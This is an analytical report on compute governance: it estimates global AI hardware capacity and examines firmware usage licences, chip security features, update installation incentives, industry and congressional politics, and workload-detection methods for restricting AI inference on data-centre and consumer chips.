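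Nvidia's chip generations differ in their security features, so it matters which ones are in use. Nvidia sold mainly A100s until 2023, then H100s and other Hopper-generation chips, and then Blackwell chips from the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's timeline. At a conference in October 2025, Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China and 6 million Blackwell chips, counting each Blackwell package as two. By January 2026, the Blackwell B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Most data-centre capacity is therefore recent, and most of Nvidia's share of it comes from H100s or newer chips.

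China has both Nvidia accelerators and Chinese-designed ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's versions for the Chinese market made up around 15 per cent of its data-centre sales during the periods when it could legally export them. Epoch AI's total also includes Huawei's Ascend chips, but not chips from smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Who designed a chip matters for control because only the holder of the signing key can issue new firmware. Nvidia could sign an update for its chips in China, but it could not make anyone there install it. An update for Ascend chips would need Huawei's cooperation and, in practice, the Chinese government's consent.

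### Many devices, a small share of capacity

Consumer devices far outnumber data-centre accelerators but do much less of the world's inference. The Steam shares imply that nearly 100 million graphics cards have 12 GB of memory or more. An RTX 3060 can do about 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an RTX 5070 about 250 trillion. If the average card in this group can do 200 trillion, a tenth of what an H100 can do, all of them together have roughly the 8-bit throughput of 10 million H100s.

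That is nominally two-thirds of the data-centre total. But data-centre operators try to keep their expensive chips busy, while gaming cards are idle for most of the day and usually run games the rest of the time. The next table accounts for these differences and assumes that data-centre chips spend half their time on inference and the other half on training, other work or idling.

| Assumption | Graphics cards, in H100 equivalents | Data centres, in H100 equivalents | Graphics cards' share |
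|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip runs models all day | 10 million | 15 million | 40% |
| Every card owner runs models two hours a day | 0.8 million | 7.5 million | 10% |
| One card owner in twenty does so | 0.04 million | 7.5 million | 0.5% |

Any figure for how many card owners regularly run local models is a guess, but one in twenty seems high. Even at that rate, the cards' share of tokens would be smaller than their share of arithmetic, because data centres serve many users each time they read a model's weights. Growth in data-centre sales since January reduces the cards' share further.

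The calculation leaves out Macs and phones. A typical Mac's graphics processor does perhaps 10 trillion operations a second, so 130 million Macs would add less than 1 million H100 equivalents. A billion phones with neural processors rated at 35 trillion operations a second would equal nearly 18 million H100s, more than all the data centres in Epoch's January estimate. But peak arithmetic is a poor measure of what phones could contribute, because a phone running at full speed soon overheats or drains its battery, and its memory holds only small models.

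### Stopping one user or limiting the total

If the aim is to stop any single person from running a dangerous model, the number of devices matters most. Someone who wants help with malware needs only one machine and can leave it running overnight. A control that reached 99 per cent of the 100 million larger graphics cards would leave a million uncontrolled, and that person could also use a Mac or an ordinary processor.

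Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take a similar view of consumer cards, though they favour strong controls in data centres. They expect that an international agreement could exempt consumer cards altogether. They accept that malicious users could still run or adapt models on these cards, but argue that such users probably could not get the weights of powerful models if developers kept the weights secure. They also consider recalling existing cards impractical. New sales restrictions would then do little to hinder people who could use an old card, so governments would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies.

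The argument for exempting consumer hardware depends on powerful models staying closed. Anyone can already download the weights of GLM-5.3, and a single desktop computer can hold them. Whether the exemption is safe therefore depends more on how dangerous the best open-weight models are than on the hardware.

If the aim is to limit the total amount of AI work, capacity matters more, and controls have better prospects. Suppose an agreement cut data-centre inference by 90 per cent, from 7.5 million H100 equivalents to 0.75 million. If every owner of a larger graphics card responded by running models for two hours a day, they would add the equivalent of 0.8 million H100s. Home users would then do about half of the world's inference, but the total would still be about four-fifths lower.

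Data-centre chips are also easier to find. A few multinational companies hold most of them and already keep records for export control. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips that lack controls, followed by a recall of some of them to add the missing hardware. They think a census could reduce unregistered computing power to roughly the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer chips.

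A company might try to evade such a limit with a building full of gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie doubt that it could do this unnoticed, because there are too few cards and a large buyer would stand out. Their argument is more convincing for training the largest models than for inference. The RTX 5090 has about 0.4 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so 24,000 of them would match 10,000 H100s, enough for a substantial commercial service. That is only 0.2 per cent of one quarter's desktop card shipments, though a larger share of RTX 5090 sales. Investigators might find the building more easily than they could spot the purchases, since the cards alone would draw about 14 megawatts at full load.

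### Security features, chip by chip

A control added to an existing chip can be only as strong as the features its maker included. Besides secure boot and rollback protection, a control may need a unique identity and protected memory. A unique identity lets a permission or report apply to only one chip. Protected memory keeps a record through a power cut and prevents the owner from rewriting it. The attestation key is the private key a chip uses for remote attestation.

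*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) found that public documentation on AI chips' security is quite limited. In the table, "unclear" means that a feature is unconfirmed, so the chip may still have it.

| Chip | Secure boot | Rollback protection | Unique identity | Protected memory | Attestation key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but spare space unknown | Yes |
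| Nvidia A100 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nvidia GeForce, recent | For some firmware | For some firmware | ID number that software can read | Fuses, spare space unknown | Not offered |
| AMD Radeon, recent | Signed firmware | Unclear | ID number that software can read | Unclear | Unclear |
| Intel Arc | Signed firmware | On at least some cards | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
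| Apple silicon Mac | Yes, but the owner can relax it | Depends on the owner's setting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| iPhone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Among the graphics chips, the H100 has the best-documented features. Nvidia's product brief, which Petrie quotes, describes a separate security chip on the board that checks the GPU's firmware before letting it start. The brief also claims rollback protection and key revocation. Key revocation lets Nvidia stop the chip from accepting firmware signed with a stolen key.

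Petrie infers that the chip has protected memory because its rollback protection must store the lowest permitted firmware version somewhere the owner can't alter. He could not tell how much of that memory is free. A design that records every licence a chip has used may need more memory than Nvidia left free.

These features do not protect the chip's usage counters. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, so a firmware control that relied on them would need a new way to protect them.

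### Gaming cards from Nvidia, AMD and Intel

Owners have less control over a gaming card than over an ordinary computer. Since the GTX 900 series of 2014, Nvidia has required its signature on firmware for some of the small controllers inside its graphics chips. For years, volunteers who tried to write their own drivers could not change the cards' clock speeds without signed firmware from Nvidia. On recent cards, Nvidia's open-source driver code reads fuses that record a minimum version for some of this firmware. A blown fuse cannot be reset, so these fuses can be used to prevent a return to older firmware.

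AMD builds a security processor into its recent Radeon chips. When the computer starts, the driver passes firmware to this processor, which checks AMD's signature before letting the other controllers run it. Intel signs the firmware for its Arc cards, and its update software includes a command that permanently raises the lowest firmware version a card will accept.

All three companies could therefore write firmware that an owner would find hard to modify, and in 2021 Nvidia used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards. Adding a new restriction to cards already sold is harder. A card keeps part of its firmware in its own memory and receives another part from the driver at every start, so an owner who updates neither the card nor the driver keeps the old version of both. Rollback protection works only after the owner installs an update, because the fuses change when the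 update runs.

Identifying individual cards remotely is also difficult. Nvidia's and AMD's software can read an ID number from each card, but the owner controls the operating system that passes it on, so a program could report a false number. To rule this out, an outside party needs a statement signed by the card itself, which Nvidia doesn't offer for GeForce cards. A company could set different restrictions for different cards, but it would struggle to prove remotely that they were in force.

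### Apple's boot chain

Apple designs both the chips and the operating system of its computers, and its boot process is the most thoroughly documented of any consumer computer's. When a Mac starts, the Boot ROM, a program fixed in its silicon, uses Apple's public key to check the next program, the Low-Level Bootloader. The bootloader checks the system's firmware and reads a file called LocalPolicy, which records how tightly the Mac should limit which operating systems it loads. The bootloader then starts iBoot, which checks the core of the operating system and hands control to it.

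The Secure Enclave, a separate processor within the chip, signs the LocalPolicy file with a key that never leaves the Enclave. It also keeps a protected record that lets the Mac detect an old copy of the file, so someone cannot copy a relaxed policy from the disk, tighten the setting, and then simply put the old copy back.

The Mac's owner can choose between three levels of security. To change the level, they have to start the Mac in recovery mode by holding down the power button, then enter an administrator's password. A program running on the Mac can't make the change by itself.

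Full Security, the default, accepts only an operating system that Apple has signed for that particular Mac. During installation, the Mac sends its unique chip number to Apple's servers, which return a matching signature. Apple can prevent owners from installing an outdated version at this level by refusing to sign it. Reduced Security accepts any version of macOS that Apple has signed for general use, including older ones. Permissive Security also accepts an operating system core that the owner has built and signed on the machine.

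Apple deliberately permits this. Asahi Linux, a volunteer project, uses the lowest setting to run Linux on Macs with M1 and M2 chips. Its developers also got the graphics processor working without Apple's documentation.

A restriction in macOS alone would therefore stop only owners who stayed with a restricted version. On a supported Mac, anyone else could install Linux and run the model there. A restriction in the graphics processor's firmware would be harder to avoid, because that firmware needs Apple's signature even when the Mac runs Linux. But Apple supplies the firmware with each version of macOS, so someone who had saved an older version, or never updated, could keep using firmware without the restriction. To prevent this, Apple would have to make Macs reject software it had previously signed, and owners would have to install the update that did so.

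iPhone owners have no such choice, because an iPhone runs only operating systems that Apple has signed for that phone. Apple routinely stops signing old versions soon after it releases new ones, so it could add a restriction on local models to an update, and owners who installed it would have no approved way to return to the earlier version. Only some Android phone makers let owners unlock the start-up process. Phones could therefore enforce a restriction better than most computers, but they also run the smallest and least capable local models.

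## Usage licences added by firmware update

A chip maker can sign new firmware for many of the processors it has already sold. In 2024, Petrie proposed using such an update to introduce offline licensing, in which a chip computes only while it holds a signed, limited licence that it can check without a network. RAND and CNAS had already described the general idea, though in RAND's version a chip without a licence slows down instead of stopping. Petrie looked for the simplest version that might work on existing chips, and his is the main proposal for blocking computation on hardware that people already own.

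The scheme was intended to enforce export controls and prevent unregulated training of the most advanced models. It would also restrict inference, because a chip without a valid licence could not run a model.

### The licence, the check and the meter

A regulator issues each licence as a small file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run for. (A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a processor's work.) The regulator signs the file with its private key, and the new firmware contains the matching public key. The chip maker signs the firmware, so an owner can't substitute a different key.

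When the chip starts, secure boot checks the firmware. The firmware then looks in the chip's memory for a licence and tests it. The licence's identity number must match the chip's, and the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used. The allowance must be a sensible figure, so a negative number fails. Finally, the signature must be valid under the regulator's public key.

If the licence passes, the firmware permanently records its number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work normally. The meter counts down with every cycle. At zero, the chip halts and the firmware checks for another licence. If there isn't one, the firmware returns an error message and the chip stays halted until the owner supplies one. Owners can load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions.

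To renew a licence, the owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number by email or through a website. The application might also have to state who owns the chip, where it is and what it is for. If a chip has no network connection, someone can carry the files to and from it. Petrie thinks chip makers should not decide who gets a licence, because they would have commercial reasons to approve their own customers, but they could distribute the licences through their existing servers.

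Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre accelerator, it lasts:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days

In a week, an H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model at 90 tokens a second for one user would produce about 53 million tokens. With twenty users at once, it could produce up to a billion. A weekly licence therefore hardly limits how much inference a chip can do, and the regulator's power comes from being able to refuse the next licence.

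Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly measure time. The count doesn't depend on whether the chip is training a model, running one or drawing a game. He expects this to make the firmware simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limiter on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work. But it also prevents the licence from allowing games while forbidding language models. A regulator who wanted that distinction would have to make it a condition of the licence and refuse to renew when an owner broke it. Inspectors or employees might reveal a breach at a company, but a person at home could break the condition with little risk of discovery.

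### How many licences a chip can record

The chip has to record which licences it has used, or its owner could load the same file every week. Ordinary flash memory is poorly suited to this because the owner may be able to rewrite the record or restore an earlier copy. Petrie suggests using spare fuses of the kind that hold the minimum firmware version. He guesses a chip might have tens or hundreds of them.

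Restarts make the shortage worse. In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its current licence, because saving the meter reading would take protected memory that the firmware can rewrite. A server may run for weeks without a restart, but many people switch off their computers every night. If each licence covers 10¹⁵ cycles and uses up one fuse, the supply lasts this long:

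| Spare fuses | Server that runs without a break | Home computer switched off every night |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7 months | 1 month |
| 100 | 22 months | 3 months |
| 300 | 5.6 years | 10 months |

Longer licences solve the problem for servers. With 100 fuses, a chip could run for five years if each licence covered 18 days, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. With 30 fuses, each licence would have to cover two months. But longer licences slow the response in an emergency. If a regulator stopped renewing 18-day licences, and owners had renewed on different days, half the chips would stop within nine days and the rest within eighteen. Chips whose owners had saved up licences would run for longer. Longer licences don't help the home computer, which would still lose the unused part of its licence every night.

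Petrie also describes a version that needs no record of past licences. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator. The regulator signs the request and returns it, and the chip then runs for a set number of operations. Old replies cannot be reused because each request contains a different number.

This would suit a data centre with a reliable connection and few restarts. If it were applied to the roughly 100 million graphics cards with 12 GB of memory or more, and every owner started their computer once a day, it would produce around 1,200 requests a second. A large web service could handle that easily. But whenever the service failed, people who had just switched on their computers would be unable to use their graphics cards, even if they had never run a language model.

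### Estimates from 2024 and what exists now

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a company could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, it could install the firmware on new chips and deliver it to existing ones within a year. He called the development figures rough because the chips' details are not public. CNAS was more cautious that year, estimating that on-chip mechanisms in general would take months to develop and deploy at best, and most likely years.

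By Nvidia's own account, the year passed without such a licence appearing on its chips. In August 2025, the company said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs had no kill switches and should not have them. A month later, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) included offline licensing in a plan for pausing very large training runs. They accepted that some of the plan's mechanisms, especially those requiring hardware changes, were not ready to deploy. None of this shows that Petrie was wrong about the engineering, because Nvidia had no commercial reason to write the firmware and no law required it.

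Companies already sell products with much of the machinery needed for usage licences. In 2023 Intel began to offer Xeon server processors with built-in accelerators that stay off until the customer buys a signed licence for that particular processor. The processor stores the licence and can record how much the customer uses the extra features. However, Intel designed the lock before selling the chips, and the processor still works without a licence.

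Nvidia's virtual GPU software is closer to an expiring licence. It lets several virtual machines (simulated computers) share one graphics processor, and each virtual machine must get a licence from a server. An unlicensed machine works normally for 20 minutes, then is limited to 15 frames a second, and after a day to 3. Nvidia enforces these limits in its driver, and hobbyists have found ways around them. The scheme still works commercially because most customers are businesses that want updates and support.

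These products make it plausible that a proof of concept could be built quickly, as Petrie estimates. They don't show how well a licence would hold up against an owner who had a strong reason to defeat it and didn't need the seller's goodwill.

### Where the design is weak

The scheme depends on two private keys staying secret. Someone who stole the regulator's key could issue valid licences, and someone who stole the chip maker's could sign firmware with no licence check. An employee of the chip maker could do similar damage by hiding a flaw in official firmware. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, or perhaps two out of three, which would protect against the theft of one regulator's key but not of the chip maker's.

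Mistakes in the firmware would be hard to correct, because an owner who found a flaw in one version could keep using that version indefinitely. The maker could publish a repaired version but would again have to persuade the owner to install it. Petrie therefore recommends outside audits and rewards for researchers who report flaws before release.

Other attacks would target the meter, the identity number or the part of the firmware that halts the chip. The meter would be harder to falsify if the firmware compared several clocks and cancelled the remaining allowance whenever they disagreed. Owners might also stockpile licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To limit this, the regulator could refuse to grant more licences until the chip provided a signed statement that it had used its earlier ones. An H100 can produce such a statement, but a GeForce card cannot.

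Petrie concedes that a firmware licence would not withstand every physical attack, but he worries most about attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. That is the right test for export control, because one smuggled H100 doesn't undermine the policy. It is the wrong test for local inference, which may need only one chip. If defeating the licence took a specialist a day per chip, unlocking a company's 10,000 accelerators would take one specialist about 27 years, while unlocking an individual's chip would take a day. A specialist could also sell unlocked cards to people who lacked the skill.

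### Getting the update installed

These protections, including rollback protection, work only once the new firmware is installed. An owner who never installs it keeps a chip with no licence check and can run downloaded models on it offline.

Petrie names three ways to get owners to install the update: requiring it by law, making the warranty conditional on it, and making future purchases conditional on it. A large cloud company and a person with one gaming card would respond to these very differently.

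A government can order a cloud company within its jurisdiction to update its chips and can fine it if it doesn't. The company has a known address, accounts and employees who may report a violation. The regulator could also request a signed statement from each H100 showing that the new firmware was installed and the old version permanently barred. Petrie notes that existing statements may not include the minimum firmware version. If they don't, the chipmaker would have to add it.

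An order to install firmware on home computers would be much harder to enforce. Nobody has a list of who owns each card, and a GeForce card can't prove to an outsider which firmware it runs. The police could find unmodified cards by searching houses, but a government is unlikely to do that over old graphics firmware. It could instead order Nvidia and AMD to put the restriction in every new driver. People who play new games would probably install one eventually, because new games often need new drivers. A person could still keep an older machine for language models and never update it. New model software might eventually need a newer driver too, but the old software would keep running the models it already supported.

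The warranty gives the maker some influence over a cloud company whose accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each and fail often enough for coverage to matter. The maker has less influence over owners of older chips whose warranty has run out. Gaming cards typically have a warranty of about three years, so most of the RTX 3060s sold in 2021 lost theirs by 2024. In the European Union, buyers also have a two-year legal guarantee from the seller, which a manufacturer can't cancel because a buyer refused an update.

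A cloud company's strongest reason to accept the update is that it will want to buy more chips. Petrie suggests that foreign buyers who refuse the update should lose their "presumption of approval", the status under which American officials expect to approve their export licences. A company that can't buy new chips will fall behind its competitors, so it has good reason to accept restrictions on the ones it already owns.

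Nvidia recently began using a similar inducement for a different purpose. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install themselves, reports on the condition and location of their accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings them preferred access to new chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

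The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell processors, not counting Hopper sales in China, so coverage is below 2 per cent. Nvidia hasn't disclosed what happens to a company that refuses the software. Monitoring software is also easier for a company to accept than a licence that can stop its business. The requirement is still evidence that a chip maker can attach conditions to supply, and the number of neoclouds that comply will show how much influence this gives it.

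The same threat of losing future supply means little to someone who buys one card every four or five years, often from a shop or a previous owner. It is also weak against companies that Nvidia can't supply anyway. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it was allowed to ship there. A Chinese company that already holds H100s would lose no future supply by refusing new firmware, and a company that bought its chips from smugglers was never on the approved list.

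### What happened with the PlayStation 3 and the iPhone

Sony once used a firmware update to remove a function from PlayStation 3 consoles that millions of people already owned. When the console went on sale in 2006, owners could install Linux through a menu option named "Install Other OS". In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz announced that he had used Linux to get past some of the console's protections. On 1 April Sony released firmware that removed the option, citing security.

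Owners could decline the update and keep Linux, but they could then no longer sign in to Sony's online service, play games online, or use new games and films that needed the new firmware. Most people had bought the console for those things. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, however, was building a supercomputer from 1,760 PlayStation 3s and didn't need an online games service, so it could keep the old firmware. Replacing broken consoles still became difficult, because Sony returned repaired ones with the new version. Someone who keeps a graphics card for running language models is in much the same position as the laboratory.

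Several American owners sued Sony. A federal court dismissed the case in 2011, an appeals court revived part of it in 2014, and Sony settled in 2018 for $3.75 million. Around 10 million consoles were eligible, so the settlement came to less than 40 cents per console. A settlement of that size would not deter a chip maker. But courts might award more over a licence that could stop a graphics card altogether, because it would take away far more than an option most console owners never used. A maker acting under a government order, however, would have a defence that Sony lacked.

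The update also gave hackers a reason to attack the console. In December 2010 a group of them, who said they wanted Linux back, showed that Sony had made an error in producing its signatures that let them work out a private key. Owners whose consoles still had suitable firmware could then run software that Sony had never approved. Sony issued new firmware, but owners who wanted to run such software could again decline to install it.

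Apple's Activation Lock, which Apple added to existing iPhones in 2013 as part of iOS 7, was a much more successful retrofit. It ties a phone to the owner's Apple account if the owner has turned on Find My. A thief can erase the phone, but can't set it up again without contacting Apple's servers, which won't activate it without the owner's password. iPhone robberies fell by 38 per cent in San Francisco and 24 per cent in London in the six months after the launch, compared with the six months before, according to figures that New York's attorney general published in 2014. Thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no equivalent lock yet, rose.

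When Apple added Activation Lock to iPhones with iOS 7, it had large advantages over a government trying to license graphics cards. Its customers wanted the update, and the lock protected them against thieves. A phone that can't be activated is also nearly useless, whereas a graphics card can start work without contacting a server. Even so, the lock has harmed people who did nothing wrong. Recyclers have had to break up working phones for parts because the previous owners forgot to remove the lock, and a market in second-hand licensed chips would have the same problem if sellers failed to transfer their registration.

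These two cases suggest that owners will install a restriction that protects them or comes with something they want. A licence for local inference would provide neither benefit to the people it is meant to stop.

### Nvidia, China and Congress

Nvidia has opposed any power to disable its chips. In an August 2025 statement, it argued that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. It said its processors are used in hospital scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres. The company compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip introduced by the US government in 1993 that gave officials a way to read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the Clipper Chip.

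Part of this argument doesn't apply to Petrie's design, because its offline licences are public and the regulator cannot send a signal to stop a chip while it is working. CNAS likewise argues that operating licences need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. The worry about a single point of failure is more serious, because a regulator that lost its key, suffered a long breakdown or came under hostile political control could leave every licensed chip without a renewal.

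The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has warned that disabling chips in health care or critical infrastructure could endanger lives if the surrounding systems have no safe way to shut down or switch to a backup. A licence with a known expiry date is less dangerous than a sudden remote shutdown, because a hospital can renew early and keep licences in reserve. Exempting chips in these settings would be safer still, but it would make them valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid the control.

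Nvidia also rejects comparisons with phone features such as remote wiping, arguing that the user chooses and controls them. Activation Lock supports this point because the owner holds the password, whereas under offline licensing the government would make the decisions and the owner would be the one restricted.

Before Nvidia published its statement, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company on 31 July 2025 to explain possible "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a less powerful accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The American government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* that the regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking, as well as unnamed American experts who believed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and disabling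 them remotely. Nvidia denied that anyone could control its chips remotely.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, such a summons is usually not a penalty under Chinese law. But the episode shows that the Chinese government would probably object to a firmware update that let an American agency decide whether Chinese computers worked. It could forbid companies to install the update. The difference between a remote switch and a licence that expires would matter little, since either would let a foreign government stop the chips.

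American legislators have considered this idea but so far have not pursued it. In 2025 Bill Foster told Reuters that his planned bill would direct regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he and the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced that May, dropped the start-up rules. In *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, the CAIS Action Fund maintains that the text explicitly rules out requiring a kill switch. CSIS describes a draft that would prohibit features able to disable a chip without due process and postpone decisions on slowing chips until after a feasibility study.

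The industry has resisted even tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the requirements were untested and might be unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but Infobae reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed it. In November Nvidia signalled openness to government limits on exports to American adversaries, which The Standard calls a notable shift.

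The Trump administration had discussed the Chip Security Act and two related bills with legislators by early November but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). At the start of December, congressional leaders agreed to put all three into the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. Even if it does, the licence check that Foster originally wanted will have to wait for his 2027 bill, which would not require licences for most gaming cards or any older chips.

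### The case for starting with large owners

Petrie's answer to the installation problem is that most AI chips belong to large companies, which can handle the paperwork, automate renewals and prove that they have updated their chips. A regulator would need the consent of only a manageable number of firms, most of which want to keep buying chips. This is a good answer for export control and for limits on very large training runs. It also applies to inference in commercial data centres, including open-weight models that customers run on rented chips, because a customer can't keep using a server after its processors have stopped.

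The firmware would have to reach a very high proportion of the chips. If owners of 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity refused the update, they would have the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, based on Epoch AI's January 2026 total. That is enough for fifteen services with 10,000 H100s each. However, these owners would find it hard to get support or replacement parts. If a country rejected the scheme, it would be easier to locate the chips there than to license them.

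Large owners would also need some assurance that the regulator would treat them fairly, since it could close a cloud business within weeks by withholding renewals. Clear legal grounds for refusal, a quick appeal and licences long enough to outlast a dispute would all help, but each would also let an owner who was breaking the rules keep running models for longer.

Making services conditional on a firmware update that adds a licence check would not work for the gaming cards, Macs and ordinary computers that run downloaded models at home. Large companies don't own this hardware, and its owners don't use those services. A government could still require the licence check on new cards. For old cards, it would have to wait for people to replace them, or find a way to interfere with AI work through the drivers and firmware that people install for other reasons.

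## Recognising and slowing AI workloads on a chip

A usage licence cannot restrict AI work without also restricting games and video editing. To restrict only AI work, a driver or firmware update would first have to distinguish it from those other uses.

### What a chip can measure

Gaming cards have usage counters similar to the H100's, which programmers use to find out why their software runs slowly.

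Language models produce distinctive readings. Most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which recent Nvidia chips do in special circuits called Tensor Cores. Ansari describes a RAND analysis that proposes a simple sign of AI work, the ratio of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication followed by an addition) to all instructions. Decode also produces a regular pattern because the chip rereads the weights for every token, up to about 60 times a second for a dense 32-billion-weight model on an RTX 4090.

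Games have a regular rhythm too, often drawing 60 frames a second, and they also use the Tensor Cores. Nvidia's DLSS software draws each frame at low resolution and fills in the detail with a neural network. Since 2025 that network has been a transformer, the design behind most language models. Photo programs use neural networks to remove noise or cut a person out of a picture. In 2021, Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* listed weather simulation, gene sequencing, deep learning and robotics among the uses people had found for its gaming cards. Such scientific programs may multiply large matrices or read the same large arrays repeatedly.

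A control that monitored only the Tensor Cores might flag a game and miss a language model. Decode for a single user multiplies each matrix by only one list of numbers, and ordinary cores can do this fast enough to keep up with the memory.

Power use is even less informative. Ansari notes that power readings alone are not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, which stands out on a building's electricity meter. An RTX 5090 at full load uses about 14 kWh a day whether it is running a language model or a game.

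Some games also contain language models. In inZOI, a life-simulation game released in 2025, a small model running on the player's graphics card can guide the characters. A detector that flagged this game would correctly identify an AI workload, but presumably not one that any government would want to stop.

### What 95 per cent accuracy would mean

The best-known result on workload recognition comes from data centres. Ansari reports that classifiers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. The classifiers were trained on collections such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds records from a university computing cluster. They used the cluster's power consumption and network traffic, along with each machine's memory bandwidth and how busy its accelerator cores were.

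This work concerned training and was done before most people had used a chatbot. The cluster's users had no reason to disguise their programs, and researchers have not systematically tested such classifiers against users who do have one. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several providers. A single card running a downloaded model generates no traffic between machines, so a detector on that card would lack one of the main signals.

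Even if a detector on gaming cards were equally accurate, a 5 per cent error rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 million people each own a card with the detector, one in twenty of them runs language models, and the detector is wrong about 5 per cent of those who do and 5 per cent of those who don't. It would correctly flag 4.75 million of the 5 million owners who run language models, but it would also wrongly flag 4.75 million of the other 95 million, so half of its alarms would be false.

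The result is much worse if the control is meant to find something rare. The lower half of the table assumes that only 10,000 owners run a particular banned model.

| Cards the control is meant to find | Error rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5% | 4.75 million | 4.75 million | 50% |
| 5 million | 1% | 4.95 million | 950,000 | 16% |
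| 5 million | 0.1% | 5.0 million | 95,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 9,500 | 5.0 million | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 1.0 million | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,990 | 100,000 | 91% |

These figures are for one check per card. If a detector with a 0.1 per cent error rate ran once a day and its mistakes were random, it would wrongly flag about 30 per cent of innocent owners at least once a year. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove most random mistakes, but real mistakes would probably not be random. A detector that mistook one game for a language model would do so every day for everyone who played it, so requiring repeated alarms would not help. The chip maker could add an exception for that game, but someone running a language model could then make its activity look like the game's.

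### Testing a graphics chip from outside

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests a method in which an outside party sends a chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with something else. The method avoids using the chip's own counters because owners can falsify them.

The researchers built four puzzles for different parts of the chip:

- The hash puzzle makes the chip try inputs until it finds one whose hash (a short fingerprint of the data) falls below a target. Many cores can search at once, and each attempt uses a lot of memory.
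- The delay puzzle is a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before. It keeps the ordinary cores busy.
- The matrix puzzle multiplies square matrices with 32,768 numbers on each side, which occupies the Tensor Cores.
- The memory puzzle fills much of the chip's memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, requires a calculation on it. The answer arrives late if the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room.

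In tests, the hash and delay puzzles ran alongside language models on a T4, an older server chip. A model with 1.1 billion weights slowed the hash puzzle moderately, and one with 7 billion slowed it more. On an H100, larger models also slowed the matrix puzzle more.

The memory puzzle gave the clearest result. The researchers put 60 GB of random data into the H100's memory and took 550 measurements. When the data was in the computer's main memory instead, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. A model with 72 billion weights could not fit in the H100's memory alongside the data, so some of the data spilled into main memory, which was detectable from the delay.

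These measurements show that a chip is busy or its memory is full, but a demanding game would have the same effects. The study sets no threshold for raising an alarm and gives no false positive or false negative rates. It tested only server chips.

The memory puzzle could restrict large models without recognising them, by taking up the memory they need. On a 24 GB gaming card, 20 GB of random data would leave room for only a small model and too little memory for many recent games. The other three puzzles run continuously, so they use more power and slow down whatever else the chip is doing, which in the tests included running the language models.

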